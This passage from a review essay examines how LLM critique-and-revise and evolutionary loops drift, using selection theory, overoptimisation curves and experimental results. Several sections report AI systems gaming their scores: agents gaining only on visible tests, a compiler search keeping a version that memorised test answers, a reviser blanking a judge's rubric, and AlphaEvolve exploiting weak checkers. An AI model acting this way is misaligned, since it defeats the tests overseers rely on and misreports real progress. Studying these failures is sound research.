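Here μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* most similar behaviours among the current candidates and an archive of earlier ones, and dist measures the difference between two behaviours.

Lehman and Stanley's best-known example is a robot in a maze. If the score rewards closeness to the exit, robots collect in a dead end that lies near the exit but on the wrong side of a wall. Getting out requires moving away from the exit, which lowers the score. Novelty search instead rewards robots for stopping where few others have stopped, so once many have stopped in the dead end, robots that go elsewhere score higher. In their experiments, novelty search found the exit far more reliably than rewarding closeness did.

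The success of novelty search depends on choosing a good behaviour to compare. Comparing where robots stop works in a walled maze because the number of stopping places is limited and one of them is the exit. If the outer wall has a gap, robots can keep finding new places to stop outside without getting any closer to the exit. The original objective is also still needed at the end, to recognise when a robot has reached the exit.

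Selecting for novelty could help with the trap of local selection in a critique-and-revise loop. If the loop also kept unusual versions, the plainer paragraph about the bridge at Tarrow Mill might survive long enough for a later round to add something true. But a version with an invented toll record would score just as high for novelty, so the loop would still need to check versions against the three notes before choosing which to keep.

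## How far does the comparison with evolution hold?

In nature, fitness is success at leaving offspring, so natural selection has no separate goal that it could fail to meet. A critique-and-revise loop is more like animal breeding or an evolutionary algorithm, where people select for something they can measure in the hope of getting something else. This comparison is also imperfect, because revisers respond to criticism, many loops have no competing versions, the same model often both writes and judges, and the prompt may contain earlier drafts.

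### Revision has a target

Unlike a mutation, a revision is an attempt to answer a critique. The evaluator's preferences therefore affect the transmission term of the Price equation as well as the selection term, so a loop can move steadily towards higher scores even if it keeps every revision.

Suppose an evaluator prefers short sentences. Random edits might lengthen sentences as often as they shorten them, so without selection the average length would stay the same. A reviser told that the sentences are too long will shorten most of them in one round. Criticism should therefore strengthen drift in whatever direction it points, such as toward more polished text. It also lets a reviser correct a wrong date in one step, which random edits would almost never do.

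Even a vague target can help a language model a great deal. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs and a scoring program chooses which ones to develop. One task was to find small Nikodym sets. A set in a finite plane of *q*² points is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve first found sets that left out only on the order of *q* log *q* points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about *q*√*q* points was possible, without saying how, a hint that random mutation could not have used. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually reached the full number.

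*EvoMO-SR* (2026) compares random variation with a language model's edits in a system that evolves formulas to fit data. On two datasets, with five runs, the formulas were less accurate on average when the system replaced branches at random instead of using the language model's edits.

Some edits by language models are accidents, although *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the models' edits as deliberate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote a model judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. In one round, the reviser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's replies, so it recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 happened to reduce the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop kept the change. The edit was much like a harmful mutation, and it survived because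 the loop's test was faulty.

Forced revision can also damage work that doesn't need fixing. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), a model solved 95.1% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. Its success rate fell to 66.5% when a second call forced it to rewrite its solutions, but rose to 96.3% when the second call let it leave them unchanged.

### Less variety than random mutation

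Selection can act only on differences between versions. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) tested how much variety language models produce without selection. A model repeatedly mutated a small program that steers an agent around a grid, and the researchers accepted every valid change for 300 steps. They counted the different programs in each chain of mutations, and the different skeletons, which are the programs' structures without details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

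| Source of mutations | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement of branches | about 270 | 143 |
| Model asked for exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Model asked for minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| Model asked for a slightly restructured program | 44 | 16 |
| Model asked for a small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |

The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, averaged over 30 chains per instruction. Most of the 50 instructions that the researchers tried led to little variety, and many chains ended up alternating between two programs. Variety also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 visited as few as six programs with one skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons.

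The model leaves the structure alone partly because the prompt asks for a small mutation. The counts also don't show whether chains with different starting programs ended up alike, so they are better evidence of low variety than of convergence. Low variety doesn't reduce revision bias, but it should weaken the selection effect in a loop that chooses among several revisions, because an evaluator has little to choose between if all four revisions are nearly the same.

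For chains without selection, cultural evolution is a closer comparison than genetic evolution, because people who retell a story change it in non-random ways. Cultural attraction theory, which Perez and colleagues drew on for their rewriting chains, describes how such changes lead to stable forms. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) points out that cultural traits can also spread between any members of a group, and that intelligent agents often design and select them.

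### Versions without competitors

If a loop keeps every revision, the texts don't compete, even when a company puts thousands of them through it, and a good report never replaces a bad one. Without selection, drift towards a flawed score should be weaker. But the loop also keeps bad revisions that a sound test would have discarded, and the next round builds on them.

Selection doesn't require a large population, however, since a score-gated loop needs only one parent and one offspring. A larger population supplies alternatives when the current best version stops improving. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) compares ways of choosing which program a language model should modify next on a circle-packing task. Choosing at random gave the slowest progress. A rule that favoured high scores but also took into account how many offspring a program already had did better than always modifying the best program.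 Georgiev and colleagues similarly found that using only their most capable models sometimes gave worse results than occasionally adding a cheaper one, perhaps because it produced different ideas.

A population should therefore help a search reach higher scores over a long run. Whether that improves quality depends on the score.

### Shared errors and remembered drafts

In an evolutionary algorithm, mutations are random and independent of the fitness measure. When one model both revises and evaluates a text, it may introduce the same errors that it fails to detect. For example, a model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty may write that date into an essay and then approve it. Using the same weights for both roles should therefore redirect drift towards the model's own mistakes and make them harder to remove. It could also shorten the drift, because the evaluator finds fewer faults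 once the text matches its preferences. Using a different model as evaluator may not solve the problem, since models of similar ability often accept the same wrong answers.

Memory is another difference. An animal inherits nothing from its grandparents except through its parents, but a reviser with the earlier drafts in its prompt can restore a caveat that disappeared three rounds ago. This should weaken random drift by making accidental losses reversible. But the reviser can also see from this history which changes raised the score, which can strengthen drift towards the evaluator's preferences. Consistent with this, Pan and colleagues found inflated essay scores when author and evaluator had equal amounts of history. In Wahi's system, the reviser remembers objections during up to three attempts to get a change approved, and Wahi warns that such retries can converge on what satisfies the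 grader instead of what the task requires.

In most comparisons of long and short histories, the drafts differ too, because the loops diverge after the first round. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) avoids this by holding the current draft and the feedback fixed, so that only the earlier dialogue varies.

### Exact checkers and leaky ones

AlphaEvolve lies between a critique-and-revise loop and a traditional evolutionary algorithm. A language model given advice produces the mutations, but AlphaEvolve also maintains a population and usually selects from it with a program that computes a score. Georgiev and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on most of them and beat it on several.

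One improvement concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve slightly refined the previous bound by finding a three-dimensional construction with at most *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points, for primes *p* that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The researchers had scored each program on many large primes, which favoured constructions that work in general. Another AI system, Deep Think, derived proofs for constructions of this kind, and in one case a third system turned the proof into a form a computer could check.

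The same search exploited loopholes when the checking was weaker. Some conditions, such as a function being positive everywhere, are hard to verify exactly, and AlphaEvolve exploited programs that tested only a finite set of points. It also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models. Whether purposeful mutation led to new mathematics or to false solutions thus depended on how sound the score was. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to three other problems, leaves it to mathematicians to ensure that the score reflects the mathematics they intend.

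A language model can be a reasonable evaluator in the search. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), language models varied and judged creative writing, and their ratings agreed reasonably well with human ratings. The method was also designed to preserve different kinds of text. But creative writing has fewer facts to get wrong than a report, so the result is weak evidence about accuracy.

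### Gains that disappear outside the visible test

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 study by the team behind *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), measures how often gains on a proxy fail to carry over. For 100 steps, coding agents proposed edits, ran a visible test and used the scores to choose which version to develop next. A hidden test then measured performance in more realistic use. A result counted as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one did not, including cases where the hidden test failed to run.

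| | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Speed up 43 small programs for graphics chips, called kernels | Improve methods for 10 problems such as scheduling and packing |
| Visible test | Speed of the kernel by itself | A limited set of cases |
| Hidden test | Speed of training a whole model that uses the kernel | The full set of cases |
| Gained only on the visible test | 73.8% | 46.8% |
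| Range across models, without self-review | 70.5% to 84.0% | 33.3% to 55.7% |

The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, with three runs of every task in each of five settings. In four settings, the agent sometimes reviewed its own history for signs of reward hacking. These reviews did not reliably reduce reward hacking. On KernelBench, a 15% chance of a review after each step lowered the reward hacking rate from 78.5% to 61.5%, but chances of 10% and 20% gave no improvement. On ALE-Bench, a review after every new best score raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

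The problem grew as the search continued. On KernelBench, the share of tasks that gained on the visible test exceeded the share that gained on the hidden test by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 points after 100. This gap can be smaller than the rate in the table because tasks that gain only on the hidden test reduce it. Some growth is expected because a longer search gives more tasks time to gain on the visible test. The growth doesn't show that real gains from the early steps later disappeared.

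A missing gain also doesn't always imply an exploit. If a kernel accounts for 1% of training time and becomes twice as fast, the whole run takes only 0.5% less time, a difference that normal timing variation could hide. The KernelBench figure is therefore good evidence that the visible score overstated progress, but weaker evidence that the agents' changes did harm.

Because all of these agents used selection, the study can't separate its effect from that of purposeful revision. The later SpecBench experiments come closer because they compare three rules, which are keeping every revision, continuing from the best version so far, and searching a tree of versions. They cover 30 larger programming tasks, with visible tests of individual features and hidden tests that combine those features. With Claude Code, the visible pass rate exceeded the hidden one by about 43 to 48 points under all three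 rules. The gap was largest with Codex when it continued from the best version so far, and with the open-source agent OpenCode under tree search.

The typical gap also grew in later steps when the loop kept every revision. A gap can therefore grow without selection, because the agents can see the test results and work towards improving them. But selection can widen the gap. In one run, tree search had a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It instead chose a version that only stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones.

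Selecting on a better measure may reduce such behaviour. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent proposed 99 rewrites of another agent's code. The rewritten agents could see one set of scores, but the outer loop kept a rewrite only if it improved results on held-out data, which they could not see. It kept seven. On separate kernel tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% (about 21 to 12 of 38 cases), although the loop had not selected for this. The agents tested all came from a single run. One change reminded the agent that hidden data would determine its final score, but Srikanth and colleagues can't say which changes were responsible for the fall.

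Prompt optimisation can open a similar gap in a loop that revises text. Wahi's rewritten prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the system more precise. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the figures come from single runs and probably cover different sets of cases. No test set is the right size to produce both percentages if every case counted each time. The increase is still far larger than the difference of about one case that Wahi usually saw between reruns.

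Prompt optimisation is also closer to evolution than revising a single text is, because changes to a prompt can persist. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi points out that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of future answers, whereas a misleading revision in a single conversation may affect one.

### An experiment with four kinds of selection

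To separate the selection effect from revision bias, an experiment could hold the reviser fixed and change only the rule for keeping revisions:

1. Collect factual drafts with their sources. Make half of them cautious and half assertive, so that convergence on a middle level would be visible.
2. In each round, have the same model rewrite the current version under the same prompt, with the sources but without a critique or earlier drafts.
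3. In one group, make a single revision and keep it. In the others, make four and keep one at random, the most fluent one, or the most accurate one.
4. After five rounds, have people who don't know which rule applied check every claim against the sources.

The final check must be separate from the score used to select for accuracy, because a winning revision's score is likely to be too high. The next table applies the earlier formula for the average change in accuracy to invented values. In this example, the reviser lowers accuracy by 0.1 standard deviations per round, and accuracy correlates at −0.2 with the fluency score and +0.5 with the accuracy score.

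| Rule | Revision bias only | Selection effect only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make one revision and keep it | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Keep one of four at random | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Keep the most fluent of four | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Keep the most accurate of four | −0.10 | +0.52 | +0.42 |

No selection and random selection should give the same average. If they don't, producing four revisions must itself change how the model writes. The difference between random selection and selection for fluency measures the harm from a fluency proxy. Here, that difference would be about 1.03 standard deviations after five rounds. With 100 drafts per group and independent random steps of size 1, chance would typically shift the difference by about 0.32, so the effect would be easy to see. If the correlation were only −0.05, it would take about 600 drafts per group for the effect to be twice the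 typical chance variation.

A second version of the experiment could give some revisers a critique of the current draft and others a critique of an unrelated draft, similar in tone and length. The unrelated critique would be the nearest equivalent of a blind mutation because it would not be aimed at the current draft's flaws.

Nobody appears to have run all four groups. The closest experiment is *EvoOtter* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026), which had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write tests that reproduce software bugs. A successful test fails on the faulty program and passes after developers fix the bug. The system starts with eight tests, keeps half in each round and has the model revise the survivors together, until one remains. Under the main selection rule, the system plants artificial faults in the program and favours the tests whose output changes most often.

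| Selection rule | Success on TDD-Bench-Verified (449 bugs) | Success on SWE-Rebench (389 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial faults | 65.9% | 51.9% |
| Language model's choice | 63.9% | 48.3% |
| Random choice | 64.4% | 49.6% |
| Artificial faults, without revision | 54.6% | 41.4% |

Removing revision lowered performance by more than ten percentage points, while the three selection rules differed by less than four. Random selection beat selection by the language model by only two bugs on one benchmark and five on the other, which is practically a tie. The difference was clearer when none of the current tests worked. On TDD-Bench-Verified, revision then produced a working test in 12.3% of cases after random selection and 6.1% after selection by the language model. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the model favoured similar tests, which left less variety to work with.

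The groups overlap somewhat, because the language model breaks ties under the rule based on artificial faults, which happens about once per bug. In every group, the reviser also receives the results of each test run, so it has real evidence of errors. No group selects for fluency, and a polished test that doesn't reproduce the bug still fails. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a text would lose if a loop repeatedly kept its most fluent revision.

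## Does the drift continue, level off or reverse?

Few measured trajectories show a text moving the same distance in every round, as it would if the reviser had a constant bias. In the chains of paraphrases, for example, expressed certainty soon levelled off for scientific findings but kept rising for radiology reports. The amount of editing and the accuracy of the text can also change differently within the same loop, so one is a poor indicator of the other.

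### Edits that shrink to almost nothing

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, ten times each. In every round the model received the paper's title, the current abstract and the same instructions, but no critique, score or earlier draft. The researchers measured the size of each edit as

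Δₜ = *L*(*Vₜ*, *Vₜ*₊₁) / max(|*Vₜ*|, |*Vₜ*₊₁|, 1)

Here *L* is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of single characters that turns one version into the next, and |*Vₜ*| is the length of version *t*. At the model's default settings, the average edit closely followed an exponential decay:

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 · e^(−0.923*t*) + 0.0070

The first term shrinks by about 60% per round. The second is a floor of about nine characters per round in a 1,300-character abstract. Wu and colleagues counted an abstract as nearly converged once two consecutive edits were smaller than 0.02 and changed the word count by less than 3%. Every abstract met this criterion, usually within one to three rounds.

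| Abstracts and setting | Average rounds to near-convergence | Returned unchanged at least once | Unchanged in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from 2025, default temperature | 2.4 | 94% | 56% |
| 50 from 2025, temperature zero | 1.4 | 100% | 92% |
| 15 from 2020, temperature zero | 1.7 | 100% | 80% |

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the original, the first revision and the tenth revision for ten of the abstracts. It picked the tenth revision every time and gave all three versions full marks for technical fidelity. Average scores rose from 4.0 to 5.0 out of 5 for clarity and from 3.5 to 5.0 for scientific style.

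This is good evidence that a strong model can stop editing when the prompt allows it. GPT-5.5 had instructions to preserve every claim and number, leave good sentences alone and avoid needless paraphrasing. The abstracts had also been published, so they probably needed little work.

The evidence about accuracy is much weaker. The judge assessed only ten trajectories, which no expert checked, and it compared the abstracts with one another rather than with the papers they summarise. Its scores are also a little odd, because conciseness rose from 3.9 to 4.2 with the first revision and then to 5.0 by the tenth, although most of the editing happened in the first round or two. A few late changes may have helped a lot, or the judge may have favoured the last version because of its position. Wu and colleagues don't say whether they shuffled the order.

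Convergence shows only that the editing stopped. The text can settle with a false sentence in place if the model revising it doesn't detect the error. Small edits can also change a claim's meaning. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" removes the hedge with five character edits, or 0.004 in an abstract of 1,300 characters, which is far below the threshold for near-convergence.

The size of an edit doesn't show its direction. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that texts settled into a two-step cycle over 15 rounds of paraphrasing, with each version resembling the one two steps earlier. Consecutive versions can therefore keep changing without the text drifting any further. Small edits can also add up if they all go in the same direction. Comparing each version with both the original and the previous version would help distinguish these cases.

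A plateau can also be temporary. In the document-editing experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points of content in the first pair of edits and only 0.6 in the tenth, but its score kept falling in a longer test. The slowdown may be partly due to the experiment's design, because most documents had fewer than ten pairs of instructions and the later edits repeated earlier ones. Losses in the first pair of edits also did not reliably predict later losses. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 preserved 91.5% and 91.1% of the content after two edits, but 48.3% and 64.1% after 20.

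### Where accuracy settles

Accuracy can level off while the answers keep changing, if right answers turn wrong as often as wrong ones turn right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe this with two probabilities. Let *k* be the chance that a correct answer stays correct in the next round, and *c* the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. If *aₜ* is the accuracy after *t* rounds, then

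*aₜ*₊₁ = *k* · *aₜ* + *c* · (1 − *aₜ*)

Accuracy stops changing at the level *U* = *c*/(1 − *k* + *c*), and the path towards it is

*aₜ* = *U* − (*k* − *c*)ᵗ · (*U* − *a*₀)

Suppose a model keeps 95% of its correct answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones in each round. Then *U* is 80%, and each round closes a quarter of the gap between the model's accuracy and *U*. A model that starts at 60% accuracy reaches about 75% after five rounds, while one with the same rates that starts at 95% falls to about 84%. Yang and colleagues call *U* an upper bound, which is correct only when accuracy starts below it.

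The researchers tested the formula with eight models on eight datasets, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. In each of five rounds, the model received only the question and its previous answer. Curves predicted from a single round closely matched the measured ones, and accuracy converged to the same level from the different starting values the researchers set. This would explain why poor first drafts gained accuracy and good ones sometimes lost it in the experiments with translations and tables, although texts are rarely simply right or wrong.

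The formula assumes that *k* and *c* stay the same from round to round. Even when constant, some values make accuracy fall from the start. This is especially likely if a wrong draft makes the next answer less likely to be correct than a fresh attempt.

### How a wrong draft holds back the next answer

*Contextual Drag* tests this directly with 11 models and eight reasoning tasks. The researchers selected problems that strong open models had solved at least twice and failed at least twice. Each model answered each problem 16 times from scratch, and 16 times after receiving a wrong solution with an instruction to check it before writing a new one. The table gives accuracy on 13 problems from one mathematics competition and 21 from another.

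| Model | AIME 2025: from scratch | AIME 2025: after a wrong draft | HMMT 2025: from scratch | HMMT 2025: after a wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

Accuracy after a wrong draft is only a rough estimate of *c*, because other models wrote the wrong drafts. By this estimate, GPT-OSS-20B would have to keep about 83% of its correct answers on the AIME problems to stay at 52% accuracy.

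GPT-OSS-20B is also the model whose accuracy fell as it kept refining its own answers, while a majority vote over fresh answers improved. The comparison favours voting because a vote pools many answers, while refinement is scored by the average accuracy of the latest answer. But this difference can't explain why the refined answers became less accurate than the first ones.

The drafts seem to influence how the models reason as well as what they conclude. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. When the models had seen a wrong draft, their solution trees were closer to the draft's than when they worked without one. On most tasks, telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. Some models partly recovered when they identified the error themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B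 remained far below its accuracy without a draft.

The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch after recognising a wrong draft. On problems from AIME 2024, this raised its accuracy after a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had achieved without a draft. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts. The tendency to stay close to a draft can therefore preserve a wrong solution as well as a good abstract.

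### Code that gains features and vulnerabilities

The clearest example of drift that continued over ten rounds comes from Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*. They started with ten pieces of C and Java code that analysis tools and expert reviewers had found free of vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each piece ten times under each of four kinds of prompt, which produced 400 versions. The researchers checked every version with analysis tools and by hand.

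Versions contained an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first two rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in the last three. The totals depended heavily on the prompt.

| What the prompt asked for | Distinct vulnerabilities per ten-round chain | Of which critical |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 15.8 | 2.9 |
| Better performance | 12.4 | 3.7 |
| Unspecified improvement | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Better security | 3.8 | 0.7 |

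In one chain, Shukla and colleagues asked GPT-4o to add features to a function that checked login tokens. The first round added a cache that could leak information through its timing. Later rounds added storage open to malicious database commands, a flawed password recovery system, and finally a complicated login procedure with errors in its logic. Shukla and colleagues observe that the code generally looked more sophisticated with each round. But nobody rated how it looked, so the study doesn't show a proxy score rising while security fell.

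Some of the increase comes from the task itself, because a program with more features gives an attacker more to exploit. Vulnerability counts rose with code complexity (correlation 0.64). Yet even the security prompts made the code less secure over the full ten rounds. They produced a net improvement in 27% of rounds, mostly the first three, but subtler flaws later outweighed these gains.

Shukla and colleagues report averages that suggest the growth slowed, though they describe it as accelerating. The count rose by about 0.7 per round between the midpoints of the first and second periods, and by about 0.4 per round between those of the second and third. Their headline figure is a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but they don't explain what baseline they used. It can't be the original code, which had no critical vulnerabilities.

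Starting with secure code also means that revision could only keep it secure or make it worse. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) reports the opposite trend for five models whose first attempts left more room for improvement. The share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 79.4% over three rounds of feedback. Most of the gain came in the first one or two rounds, and later rounds occasionally undid repairs. The two results are compatible if revision moves code towards an intermediate level of security, although the studies used different models, prompts and measures. Asking for security isn't a reliable safeguard, as *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports a degradation rate of 28.6% across 96 chains of revisions by GPT-4o even with explicit instructions to strengthen security.

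### Why true quality can peak

Studies of overoptimisation select increasingly hard for a proxy and measure what happens to the quality it stands for. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) plotted the classic curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a large reward model, trained to predict human preferences, as the true standard. They trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as proxies, then selected for high proxy scores either by keeping the best of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to raise the score.

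They measured how far selection had moved the answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* before selection and π(*y*) its probability afterwards, then

KL = Σ π(*y*) · ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

For the best of *n* answers, this equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* = √KL, the gains in true reward followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for the best of *n*

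*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the second at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). On the first curve, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, keeping the best of 4 answers gains 0.64 points of true reward, the best of 148 gains 1.00, which is the peak, and the best of 60,000 gains only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

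Random, normally distributed scoring errors don't explain the decline, because quality would still rise, only by less than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to selection finding answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Refreshing the proxy can delay the decline. If reinforcement learning covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a newly trained proxy for each, the formula gives an extra gain of β*d* ln *k*. This assumes that the constants stay the same and that the stage distances sum to *d*.

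Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a limit that depends on the proxy's information. If true rewards have a standard deviation of σ and the proxy learns from *M* comparisons, the gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *K* is the permitted KL divergence, and *p* is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Even with *p* = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the information limit by only about 37%. In experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true standard, the best achievable gain grew roughly as √(ln *M*).

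Their proof also shows when true reward would level off instead of falling. If the proxy scores each answer at its expected true reward given the available comparisons, stronger selection on that proxy can't lower expected true reward. The gains stop once selection has used all the information in the comparisons. Expected true reward can fall only if the proxy scores some answers higher than the comparisons justify.

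### Rise, peak, fall or recovery

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, relate the shape of the curve to how true quality changes with the proxy score. Let *u* be an answer's percentile on the proxy, from 0 to 1, and *r*(*u*) the average true quality at that percentile. The expected quality of the best of *n* is

*f*(*n*) = ∫₀¹ *r*(*u*) · *n* · *u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u*

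As *n* grows, the weight shifts towards the answers with the highest scores. This gives four possible shapes.

| As *n* increases, true quality | Among low-scoring answers, a higher score means | Among top-scoring answers, a higher score means |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Better quality | Better quality |
| Rises, then falls | Better quality | Worse quality |
| Falls, then recovers | Worse quality | Better quality |
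| Falls from the start | Worse quality | Worse quality |

For example, if *r*(*u*) = *u* − *u*¹⁰/2, quality improves with the score up to about the 84th percentile and then declines. The expected quality is 0.45 for a single answer, peaks at 0.67 for the best of 6 and falls to 0.59 for the best of 32. If *r* starts to decline at a much lower percentile, expected quality can fall from the start, with the best of two worse than a single answer.

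The curve has at most one turning point if *r* changes direction at most once. Khalaf and colleagues omit this condition and state the result for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose quality is 1 between the 14th and 61st percentiles and again between the 99.8th and 99.95th, and 0 everywhere else. Expected quality then falls from 0.47 for one answer to 0.04 for the best of 30, rises back to 0.47 for the best of 900, and falls again.

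In one experiment, the proxy used to score answers was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Even so, with more than about 50 candidates, always picking the highest-scoring answer did worse than a tuned rule that sometimes picked lower-scoring ones. The tuned rule improved expected quality by about 10%. With small proxies trained on noisy preferences, true quality peaked and then fell in some runs, and in others the proxy conflicted with true quality throughout.

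A loop that keeps the best of several revisions also combines a fixed evaluator with growing selection. Repeated rounds can select more strongly than a single choice among the same total number of revisions. Keeping the best of four adds at most 0.64 per round to the KL divergence from choosing at random. Ten rounds produce only 40 revisions but can add up to 6.4, about as much as choosing the best of 1,600 answers at once.

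But the curves don't directly show what happens over rounds of revision. Best-of-*n* selection draws all its answers from the same source, whereas a loop's next revisions depend on the version it kept. A reviser also has its own bias, may respond to criticism and can stop making changes. If a loop keeps every revision, the evaluator's scores don't affect which versions survive, so selection can't explain a peak in quality. Most of these experiments also used a model as the true standard, and a loop could produce answers that this model scores too highly.

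### What favours each shape

Early gains are most likely when the first draft has obvious room for improvement. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) describes a system that writes and refines formulas for how materials deform. On skin data, the hardest of its datasets, average accuracy rose with each round. On brain tissue, only the first refinement helped. On rubber, where the system found accurate formulas early, accuracy showed no clear trend.

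Drift is more likely to level off when the prompt sets a limited goal and lets the reviser return the text unchanged. Returning code unchanged can never satisfy a request for another feature, so the code can keep growing and acquiring flaws. Task size also matters. *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports clearer gains from repairing individual files than from repairing whole projects, where later rounds often had to deal with the side effects of earlier repairs.

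Quality is most likely to fall from the first revision when the draft is already good or when the model is easily misled by its own mistakes. How easily a model is misled varies widely between models, as the contrast between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B shows. For an easily misled model, keeping a wrong solution in the prompt can give worse results than starting again.

Quality is more likely to rise and then fall when the loop fixes the real faults first and then keeps changing the text in a direction that no longer helps. This happened with the advice to rice farmers, although that loop did not select by score. In a loop with selection, an evaluator that misjudges only the highest-scoring texts can cause the same rise and fall.

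Recovery after a decline has the least evidence. GPT-4's essays were improving by the last round, after a period in which the model overrated them, but they had not been shown to get worse first. Khalaf and colleagues' condition for recovery is an evaluator that misranks poor texts but ranks the best ones correctly. This is possible in principle, but none of these revision experiments tested whether it occurs.

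## What makes further rounds improve accuracy?

A round of revision can change the accuracy of a set of answers in only two ways. It can turn wrong answers into right ones, or right answers into wrong ones. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues write this as an identity:

change in accuracy = share corrected − share spoiled

Both shares are measured against all the questions, which makes spoilage easy to underestimate. If a model has 80 of 100 answers right, a round that corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils only 10% of the right ones gains 6 answers and loses 8, leaving 78 right. Unlike the earlier formula for the level at which accuracy settles, the identity holds even if these rates change from round to round. A loop can therefore become more accurate by correcting more or by spoiling less, and many remedies do mainly one of the two.

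### Refining answers before a vote

Bilal and colleagues used the identity to study a loop with no outside information. The model writes eight independent solutions to a mathematics problem, refines each one over four rounds and then takes a majority vote. In each round, it continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. The table gives the average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

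| Model | Vote among eight fresh answers | Answer preferred by a separate scoring model | Vote after four rounds of refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 42.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 15.0% | 25.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 23.3% | 24.9% |

Refinement helped all four models, but each refined solution takes 13 model calls instead of one. The same total number of calls would have been enough for a vote among 104 fresh answers, but Bilal and colleagues did not run that comparison. They argue that extra answers would mostly repeat each other, since the number of distinct lines of reasoning on one set of problems rose only from about 1.2 with two solutions to 2.5 with 32. Repeated answers can still help a vote, though, as long as the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one.

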